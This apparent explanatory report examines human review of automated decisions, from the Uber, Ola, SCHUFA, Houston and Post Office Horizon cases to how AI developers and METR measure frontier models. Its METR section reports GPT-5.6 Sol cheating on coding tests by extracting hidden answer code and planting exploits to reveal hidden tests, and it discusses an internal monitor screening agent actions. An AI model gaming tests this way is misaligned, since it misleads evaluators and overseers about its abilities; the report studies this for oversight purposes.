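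In March 2021 the district court accepted that people had made the decisions. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about the same procedure, holding that Uber had not shown that its employees' part was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and WageIndicator's *April 2023* says there was no personal contact with the drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, describes the ruling as valuable for its detail on what genuine human involvement should include.

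Uber did not describe the two employees' work fully enough to show what they could see. A second employee adds little protection if both start from the same system flag. The most obvious independent evidence was the driver's own account. A driver might say that he took a strange route because a road was closed, and Uber could check that against traffic records.

The Court of Appeal ruled on what Uber had to tell the drivers and did not decide whether they had committed fraud. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court did not let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining algorithmic decisions. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had still not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply.

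*Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021) describes an earlier case, in which an Amsterdam court ordered Uber in April 2021 to reinstate dismissed drivers. This order is weaker evidence because Uber did not defend the case, so the court gave judgment by default without testing either side's evidence.

### A fraud score without an accusation

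The Court of Appeal ruled on Ola, another ride-hailing company, on the same day. WageIndicator lists what the drivers wanted to see, including a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and information on how Ola allocated journeys. The court ordered Ola to explain how it used the scores and profiles.

A probability score is harder to dispute than Uber's finding of fraud because it doesn't accuse the driver of any particular act. A driver who learns that Uber suspects him of faking a trip on Tuesday can produce his records for that day, but neither a driver with a high fraud score nor a manager who sees only the score knows which trips raised it. In 2021 the lower court had also found that Ola made some deductions from drivers' earnings automatically, with no person reviewing them.

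In a separate case against Uber decided that day, according to WageIndicator, drivers sought information about matching, pricing and how Uber calculated their average ratings. *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court's Uber & Ola rulings*, a summary from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, describes the combined result as a right to personal data and to meaningful information about the logic of these systems. This lets a driver challenge a score, but it does not require anyone to check the score before acting on it.

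### When a score counts as the decision

Companies can try to avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate a score and another make the decision. The EU Court of Justice considered this arrangement in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, decided on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a person a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it gave only general information, citing trade secrecy.

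SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also found that accepting SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in protection, because only the lender would be making a "decision" and it could not explain a score whose calculation it did not know.

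The test depends on how much a score influences the person who receives it, which is close to the weight *w* in the anchoring formula. The court set no numerical threshold. A high refusal rate does not prove that the score influenced the lender, because the lender could have reached the same decisions by examining applicants' income itself.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. A worker might therefore not get to see everything.

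### Houston's value-added scores

Uber's reviewers worked from an office and had never met the drivers. Schools are a better setting for independent review because a principal can watch a teacher work. Houston's school district combined such observations with a score from the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), which it licensed from the software company SAS in 2011. Courthouse News describes EVAAS as a proprietary algorithm that compares the test results of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course.

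Education Week (2017) reports that value-added measures made up a significant part of a teacher's evaluation between the 2011–12 and 2015–16 school years, and that the district could dismiss teachers on the result. The union and several teachers sued in 2014. According to the American Federation of Teachers, whose local branch brought the case, one of those teachers, Daniel Santos, had won awards for his teaching but received an "ineffective" rating from EVAAS. The education historian and campaigner Ravitch (2017), a critic of these scores, writes in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* that 221 teachers were dismissed over their scores in a single year, though a teacher's dismissal can have several causes.

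The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (Smith, 2017) in *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* described the use of private algorithms to dismiss teachers as a new question for courts in the region. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas did not object in general to employers measuring performance with numbers, but he saw a tension between the secrecy of commercial algorithms and the constitutional right to due process.

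The judge found that teachers had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were correct. SAS kept its code secret, and the district did not verify the scores itself. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them even with much more access than a teacher would have. The district accepted that mistakes were possible but was reluctant to correct them, because correcting one teacher's score would mean running the analysis again, which could change other teachers' scores.

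Smith allowed the teachers' claim about fair procedure to go to trial and rejected their other constitutional claims. He did not find that the scores were wrong. In his view, a government may lawfully use a crude measure if it is rationally connected to a legitimate aim. The parties settled in October 2017, before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores they could not verify.

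### Principals who saw the scores

The principals had seen evidence that SAS had not, so their classroom ratings could have served as a check on EVAAS, but only if they did not adjust those ratings to match the EVAAS scores. The Houston teachers alleged that the district pressed principals to make the two match. If a principal watches a good lesson, sees a low score and lowers the rating, the teacher's file contains two poor results that look like separate findings.

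Geiger and Amrein-Beardsley (2017) call this practice "artificial conflation" in *Administrators Gaming Test- and Observation-Based Teacher Evaluation Methods*. Their article is a commentary, so it explains the practice but does not measure how common it was. Amrein-Beardsley also testified for the Houston teachers.

Better evidence that scores influence principals comes from New York City. In *Information and Employee Evaluation* (2012), Rockoff, Staiger, Kane and Taylor gave value-added estimates for teachers to a randomly chosen group of principals and withheld them from others. These principals moved their own ratings of teachers towards the estimates, more when an estimate was precise and less when they already had good information about the teacher. Teachers with low estimates also became more likely to leave these principals' schools.

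This looks more like sensible learning than blind deference, and student test scores improved slightly in those schools. Kane later testified for the Houston district, which defended its use of such estimates. But once principals had revised their ratings in response to the estimates, a district could not cite the match between the two as proof that the estimates were accurate.

### Horizon's shortfalls

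The same questions arise with software that contains no AI. From 1999 the UK Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed sub-postmasters. Horizon recorded each sale, payment and delivery of cash, and calculated how much money should be in the branch. If it calculated £12,000 and the sub-postmaster counted £9,000, Horizon showed a shortfall of £3,000.

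Theft or a counting mistake can cause such a gap, but so can the software. In what became known as the Dalmellington bug, a sub-postmaster transferred £8,000 to another counter, the screen appeared to freeze, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The branch then appeared to be £24,000 short. Recounting the cash would not reveal the error, because the error was in the figure the cash was supposed to match.

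Post Office investigators treated shortfalls as losses that the sub-postmaster had to explain. Jo Hamilton ran a village branch in Hampshire. An investigator examined the Horizon printouts in her case and reported that he could find no evidence of theft, but the Post Office charged her with theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting, and the Post Office dropped the theft charge.

Her plea points to a problem that other sub-postmasters faced too. To open in the next accounting period, they had to declare that their cash matched Horizon's figure or make up the difference. Someone who could not find the missing money or afford to replace it might sign a false declaration to keep the branch open. The declaration then became evidence of dishonesty, even though the shortfall might never have existed.

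The Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the independent evidence. Fujitsu kept detailed transaction logs and records of known errors, and its staff could change branch accounts remotely. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the Post Office knew of bugs that a sub-postmaster would not notice, but it did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. The defendants therefore had to prove that the system was faulty without being able to inspect it.

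In December 2019, in a case brought by more than 500 sub-postmasters, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. It held that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a figure from an unreliable system as a definite loss and leaving the accused to disprove it. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

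Counts of the people affected vary. Solicitors Journal gives more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, and the Law Gazette gives more than 900 between 1999 and 2015. *Post Office scandal*, a Press Association report by Lloyd, refers to about 1,000 people wrongly prosecuted. The lowest figure is roughly the number of people the Post Office itself prosecuted, while the higher ones include cases that other prosecutors brought.

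### The presumption that a computer works

A change in English law made these prosecutions easier. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office had told the Commission that prosecutions for theft or false accounting might fail merely because the evidence did not meet the rule's "technical requirements".

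Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The UK Ministry of Justice explains in its 2025 call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, that this presumption can be rebutted. If the defence shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working. But to show this, a sub-postmaster needed some sign of a fault, and often the only one she had was the shortfall itself.

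The barrister Paul Marshall, whose argument Solicitors Journal summarises, traces the presumption that computers work correctly to the mistaken beliefs that operators can see most computer errors and that operators cause most of them. Neither was true of Horizon. A system can also be reliable overall while many of the shortfalls it reports are false. Suppose that among 10,000 monthly branch accounts, the software creates a false shortfall in 10 and sub-postmasters steal money in another 10. Horizon is right about 99.9 per cent of the accounts, yet half of its shortfalls are false. A court that knows only that the system is generally reliable could convict an innocent person as often as a guilty one.

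In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back section 69 through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. She argued in the debate that a lone defendant cannot look inside a corporation's system to find a hidden flaw (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The law reform charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament on the amendment and linked it to the growing use of AI evidence (JUSTICE, *Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026).

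Baroness Levitt, the justice minister, agreed that the presumption can be an enormous obstacle for defendants, but she objected to the amendment's breadth, as Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill* records. She said the old wording would now cover text messages, medical records and printouts from the vehicle licensing agency, and that having to prove every such computer worked could halt the criminal courts. She saw a stronger case for a rule limited to convictions based solely or mainly on computer evidence. Baroness Kidron, who supported the amendment, answered this line of argument by saying that the widespread use of computer evidence gives the law more reason to examine it.

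In its call for evidence, the Ministry of Justice had suggested that the rule could be narrowed to cover material that software generates, such as accounting figures and the output of automated fraud detection, but not material that a device only records, such as messages and photographs. The narrower rule would still cover a figure from Horizon or an AI system's finding that a worker had committed fraud.

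Section 69, which required proof that a computer system was working properly, might not have protected every sub-postmaster. In *R v Shephard* in 1993, the House of Lords ruled that the witness giving this proof did not need to be a computer expert, and allowed a store detective to vouch for a shop's tills. Such a requirement gives little protection if a court accepts a general assurance from the organisation that relies on the system. Some branches used an earlier accounting program, Capture, between 1992 and 2000, and the first Capture conviction to reach the Court of Appeal dates from 1998, when section 69 was still in force.

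Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment in February, and peers returned to the subject on 10 March. By then the government planned to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, rather than the bill. One peer welcomed the plan but complained that it left the presumption in place, according to Parallel Parliament. Kidron asked how an accused person could make a case without proper access to the system. The bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026, according to UK Parliament.

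The public inquiry into Horizon is also unfinished. The first volume of its report, on the human impact and compensation, came out in July 2025. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found a real possibility that 13 people had taken their own lives because of what happened to them, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest possible date for the rest of the report and described even that as very unlikely. The police are waiting for the full report before they recommend charges.

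By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* also announced an independent investigation of the software that branches used before Horizon.

### New European duties for reviewers

The courts in these cases examined reviews after harm had occurred, while two EU laws set requirements for reviewers in advance. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that employers use to evaluate workers' performance or decide on promotion and dismissal.

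Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a term the article uses. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Uber's failure to explain its reviewers' qualifications would also be a problem under that rule.

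Awareness may not be enough to prevent over-reliance, since the students in Skitka's study and the raters in Jain and colleagues' study relied too much on their systems despite being warned. Article 14 does not require reviewers to record a judgement before seeing the system's output, or employers to measure how many of the system's errors their reviewers catch.

An amending law that came into force in July has also delayed these duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for employment systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already subject to EU safety law.

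The Platform Work Directive of 2024 is narrower but more specific. It covers companies such as Uber that organise work through digital platforms, whether or not their workers are employees. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate the effects of decisions that their automated systems make or support. They must employ enough people to do this, give them the authority to override the system, and not dismiss or punish them for overriding it. That last rule addresses the problem faced by the supervisor at the customer-service firm, whose manager holds her high override rate against her.

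The platform must give written reasons to a worker who loses an account. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law, so a driver's protection will depend partly on how each country does so.

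Uber's old procedure would formally meet the first of these requirements, because two people approved each deactivation. A national court would still have to decide whether they had really made the decision, as the Amsterdam judges did under the GDPR. The directive also does not specify what evidence the reviewer must examine, so a platform could send a driver a detailed and punctual reply based entirely on the flag that led to his deactivation.

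## Developers' published measurements of their own systems

AI developers hold records about their own systems, including logs of what agents did and scores for unreleased models. Outsiders can read the figures developers publish from those records, but they can't see the records themselves. Similarly, the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that could have shown whether the shortfalls Horizon reported were real.

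### How much of its own research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. The figure comes from the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measurements of agent oversight and of how the company divides its computing power.

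IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its model-development work. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then researched how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model judged the level of automation.

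The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that had rated more than sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5 and described its list as a first attempt. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, AI at level 3 ("collaborates") does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4 ("leads"), it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Level 5 is full autonomy, which Claude did not reach in any area that Anthropic measured.

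The share at level 4 was under 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March. A count of tasks above a threshold can rise much faster than the underlying ability. Suppose a person had to step in four times during a typical task in February and twice in August, and the judge counted a task as "led" if a person stepped in no more than twice. The index would rise from almost nothing to most of the work, although people were only stepping in half as often.

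The share of work at level 4 also depends on a fine distinction between levels 3 and 4. More than 90 per cent of the work was rated level 3 or above, so at least 64 per cent was rated level 3. If the judge had wrongly promoted one in ten of the tasks that belonged at level 3, the true share at level 4 would be about 19 per cent. But a consistently generous judge would have inflated the February figure too, so this kind of error is unlikely to explain the whole rise, provided Anthropic rated both months in the same way.

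Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. The separate judge is only a partial check because it is also a Claude model and worked from Claude's findings. AI judges can make the same mistakes as the system they score, so it would be a stronger check if people rated a random sample of the tasks from the original records.

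Outsiders cannot test Anthropic's 26 per cent figure without access to the records. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic believes other labs could reproduce the index with their own data and third-party validation. This would show whether the method works elsewhere, but it would not test Anthropic's own figure.

The oversight figures have a different weakness. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and a monitor screened each action before it happened. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a person. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed a lot, just as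 the customer-service firm's 94 per cent success rate depended on cases nobody opened. Someone would need to examine a sample of the actions the monitor allowed to find out which.

### One evaluation with three results

An outside evaluator still has to decide how to score a test. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its results differed by a factor of more than 20 depending on a single scoring decision.

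METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half of the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need. As eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, it is not how long the model can keep running. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures, which can take this form:

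P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks.

The calculation needs a rule for whether cheating counts as success, because GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

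| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each way of scoring an attempt in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, far longer than any task in the test.

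METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. Even the standard method depends on detecting the cheating, since an unnoticed exploit counts as a success. METR also believes that task and prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats. A manager who saw just one of these values on a dashboard, without the rule used to calculate it, would have no sign of the problem.

METR, an outside evaluator, still had to decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerously capable. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, relying on the long-term trend and on OpenAI's own scores from other benchmarks, which the company had shared.

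OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR understood this approval as a check for confidential information and says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked risk conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Developers who felt faster than they were

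Developers of AI systems also cite their users' experience, but users can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR published a trial in which 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 39 per cent.

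METR's earlier finding that AI tools slowed programmers down is out of date. In February 2026 METR reported newer data in which programmers from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals included zero. By then, many programmers were keeping tasks out of the study if they did not want to do them without AI, which probably removed some of the tasks where it helped most. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier. But the newer results do not show that people had become better at judging their own speed.

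People can also describe a real gain misleadingly. For a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) distinguished speed from value. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week. She works much faster, but the AI adds little value if the dashboard was not worth a week's work and she would never have built it by hand.

Replacing people's estimates with an AI judge's does not remove the difficulty. In an exploratory study of coding transcripts from seven of its own staff, METR (2026) used a model to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. METR warns that the resulting figure for time saved is probably too high and that it had checked the judge against only 34 known times.

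Output counts are harder to misremember, but they also need interpretation. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that this implies coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His argument depends on each line of code being as useful and concise as before. If agents wrote twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase would mean only four times as much finished software. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and he notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

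### Staff reports inside a risk assessment

These errors matter more when a developer uses staff reports to judge whether its models are safe. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to help assess how far AI could automate the company's research. METR's review, published in May, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The review criticised the survey's sample size, framing and lack of detail, and cited METR's own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

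According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, by October Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model considered themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with an older model. Over the year from October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models grew about 1.9 times as fast as before.

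The two numbers measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how wrong the staff were. Suppose staff spend half of a research project working and half waiting for training runs. If they really worked 12 times as fast and the wait stayed the same, the project would finish only 1.85 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence, partly for this reason and partly because staff put little effort into answering the informal Slack polls.

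### A hospital's check on a vendor's claim

In an older example from medicine, outsiders tested a developer's figure on their own data. Epic Systems, a US company that sells software for patient records, supplied hospitals with a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where guessing scores 0.5.

In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with the records of 38,455 hospital stays and obtained an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold Epic recommended, the model missed 67 per cent of patients who developed sepsis. It still raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

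The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its high scores may have reflected a suspicion that a doctor had already acted on. Doctors' records were therefore not a fully independent test of it. In 2024 Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, examined the original model's scores at different points in a patient's stay. Its AUROC was about 0.62 before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and close to chance before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

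The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of sepsis and reduced its reliance on antibiotic orders. Epic also advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 result came from the older version, so the new one needs its own tests.

Michigan's researchers could do this because the hospital held the patients' records and ran the model itself. Outsiders who want to check the R&D Automation Index can't do the same, because no independent institution both holds the relevant records and runs the system.

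### What only the developer can see

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks show what models can do but not how much they speed up AI development, and that measuring the speedup requires evidence from inside the companies. This is the best argument for letting developers measure themselves, because the public would know even less if they published nothing until outsiders could verify it.

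METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to scores for unreleased models, data on computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

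A system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's benchmark estimate rose to 1.9 times because it included newer models that the public could not test. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have argued that, apart from one jump, the rate had not changed.

The estimate still depends on choices that an outsider might make differently. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysis treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR also used Anthropic's own version of a public index, which covers tasks with easily checked answers and may exaggerate progress on other work. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace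 look more remarkable.

METR's estimate doesn't confirm the 26 per cent in the R&D Automation Index either, because it measures how quickly models improve, while the index measures how much of the work Claude leads. If staff were waiting for computing power, Claude could lead more of the work without the models improving any faster.

### A public figure that was too low

A developer's account of its system can also understate what the system does. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators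 in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's safety policy ties extra precautions to how much AI accelerates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also found that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

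This doesn't prove that Anthropic chose its wording to avoid the threshold, since the private version was uncertain too. Although high figures can help advertise a product, low ones can suggest that a safety limit is still some way off, so readers can't correct a developer's figures by always marking them down.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators from several organisations. It plans to give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as the index. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, compares the planned access to that of employees. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match the commitment.

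METR's investigation was a separate project that began before the pledge, but it gives an idea of what such evaluators could achieve. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's conclusion was less favourable to Anthropic than the public risk report's, and Anthropic let METR publish it.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he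 argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about.

That is a serious reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. METR also relied on Anthropic for the data, which two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting and analysing. In a few cases, the company withheld information it considered too sensitive. Evidence is not fully independent when the developer selects it, even if an outsider interprets it.

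Embedded evaluators could improve on this if they can search the records themselves. For the R&D Automation Index, they could draw their own sample of tasks, rate them before seeing Claude's ratings, and publish how often the two sets of ratings agreed without revealing what any task involved. Whether they can do this depends on the terms of their access and their right to publish. A promise of access "comparable" to an internal team's does not settle whether they can publish.

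In his 5 November statement, McCandlish described the embedded evaluators as part of Anthropic's commitment but did not name any of them or report their findings. He promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing.

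## Trials of review procedures that keep judgement independent

If an outside evaluator rated Anthropic's tasks before seeing Claude's ratings, Claude's ratings could not influence the evaluator's. The supervisor at the customer-service firm could do the same by marking each case from the transcript and the ledger before she sees the agent's summary or the dashboard score. Her first mark would be the E of the anchoring formula, and the firm could use it to test the agent's reports even if she later changed her mind. It is less certain that judging first also improves her final decision.

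### Judging before the AI's answer appears

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. Others waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

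When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants in the three slower designs followed it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent in the comparison groups. They found the right ingredient in 27 per cent of these cases, while the comparison groups found it in 8 per cent. People working without AI found it in 49 per cent, so the slower designs undid only part of the harm caused by the AI's wrong picks.

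The 48 per cent figure pools all three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so it does not estimate the effect of judging first alone. The slower designs did not improve overall accuracy, which was 57 per cent with them and 56 per cent without. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that participants in the slower designs did about 5 percentage points worse when the AI was right.

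Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found a similar trade-off among experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's estimates from the start, and eight recorded their own diagnoses before the estimates appeared. Those who saw the estimates from the start reported 71 per cent of the findings that the AI flagged, and those who diagnosed first reported 65 per cent.

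The researchers separately analysed the findings on which they expected experts to agree, where the correct answers were most reliable. When the AI was right about these, radiologists who judged first were 94 per cent accurate and the others 96 per cent. When it was wrong, the figures were 66 and 62 per cent. Over all findings, the two groups were 90 and 91 per cent accurate. A trial with 19 people cannot reliably detect differences this small. Fogliato and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on predicting rearrests in which the order made no detectable difference.

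Both groups of radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image, so judging first took no extra time. However, those who judged first were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. A firm that relies on second opinions may therefore need to make them automatic.

In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 doctors worked through written cases based on real patients. One group could use a customised version of GPT-4 from the start, and the other gave their own answers before consulting it. The first group averaged 85 per cent and the second 82 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about 9 percentage points.

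Judging first had little chance to help in this trial, because the AI alone scored close to 90 per cent and doctors without it scored 75. If an AI is much better than the people using it, a procedure that makes them follow it less often will tend to lower their accuracy. The 75 per cent figure came from the initial answers of the doctors who judged first. Recording those answers was useful because it gave the researchers a measure of unaided performance that they could not have got from the final answers.

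Judging first added 57 seconds to the roughly ten and a half minutes spent on each case, but this difference could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference rose to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. An extra 57 seconds on each of the supervisor's 1,000 cases would add up to nearly 16 hours.

The doctors' answers also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, when the AI had seen the doctor's three initial diagnoses, its suggestions included all three 48 per cent of the time. When it had not seen them, its suggestions included all three of the diagnoses that doctors had given for the same case 3 per cent of the time. The AI was influenced even though Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers. AI judges also anchor on earlier scores in their prompts,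 so a firm that wants two independent opinions should keep the supervisor's mark out of the judge's prompt.

### When a first answer becomes hard to change

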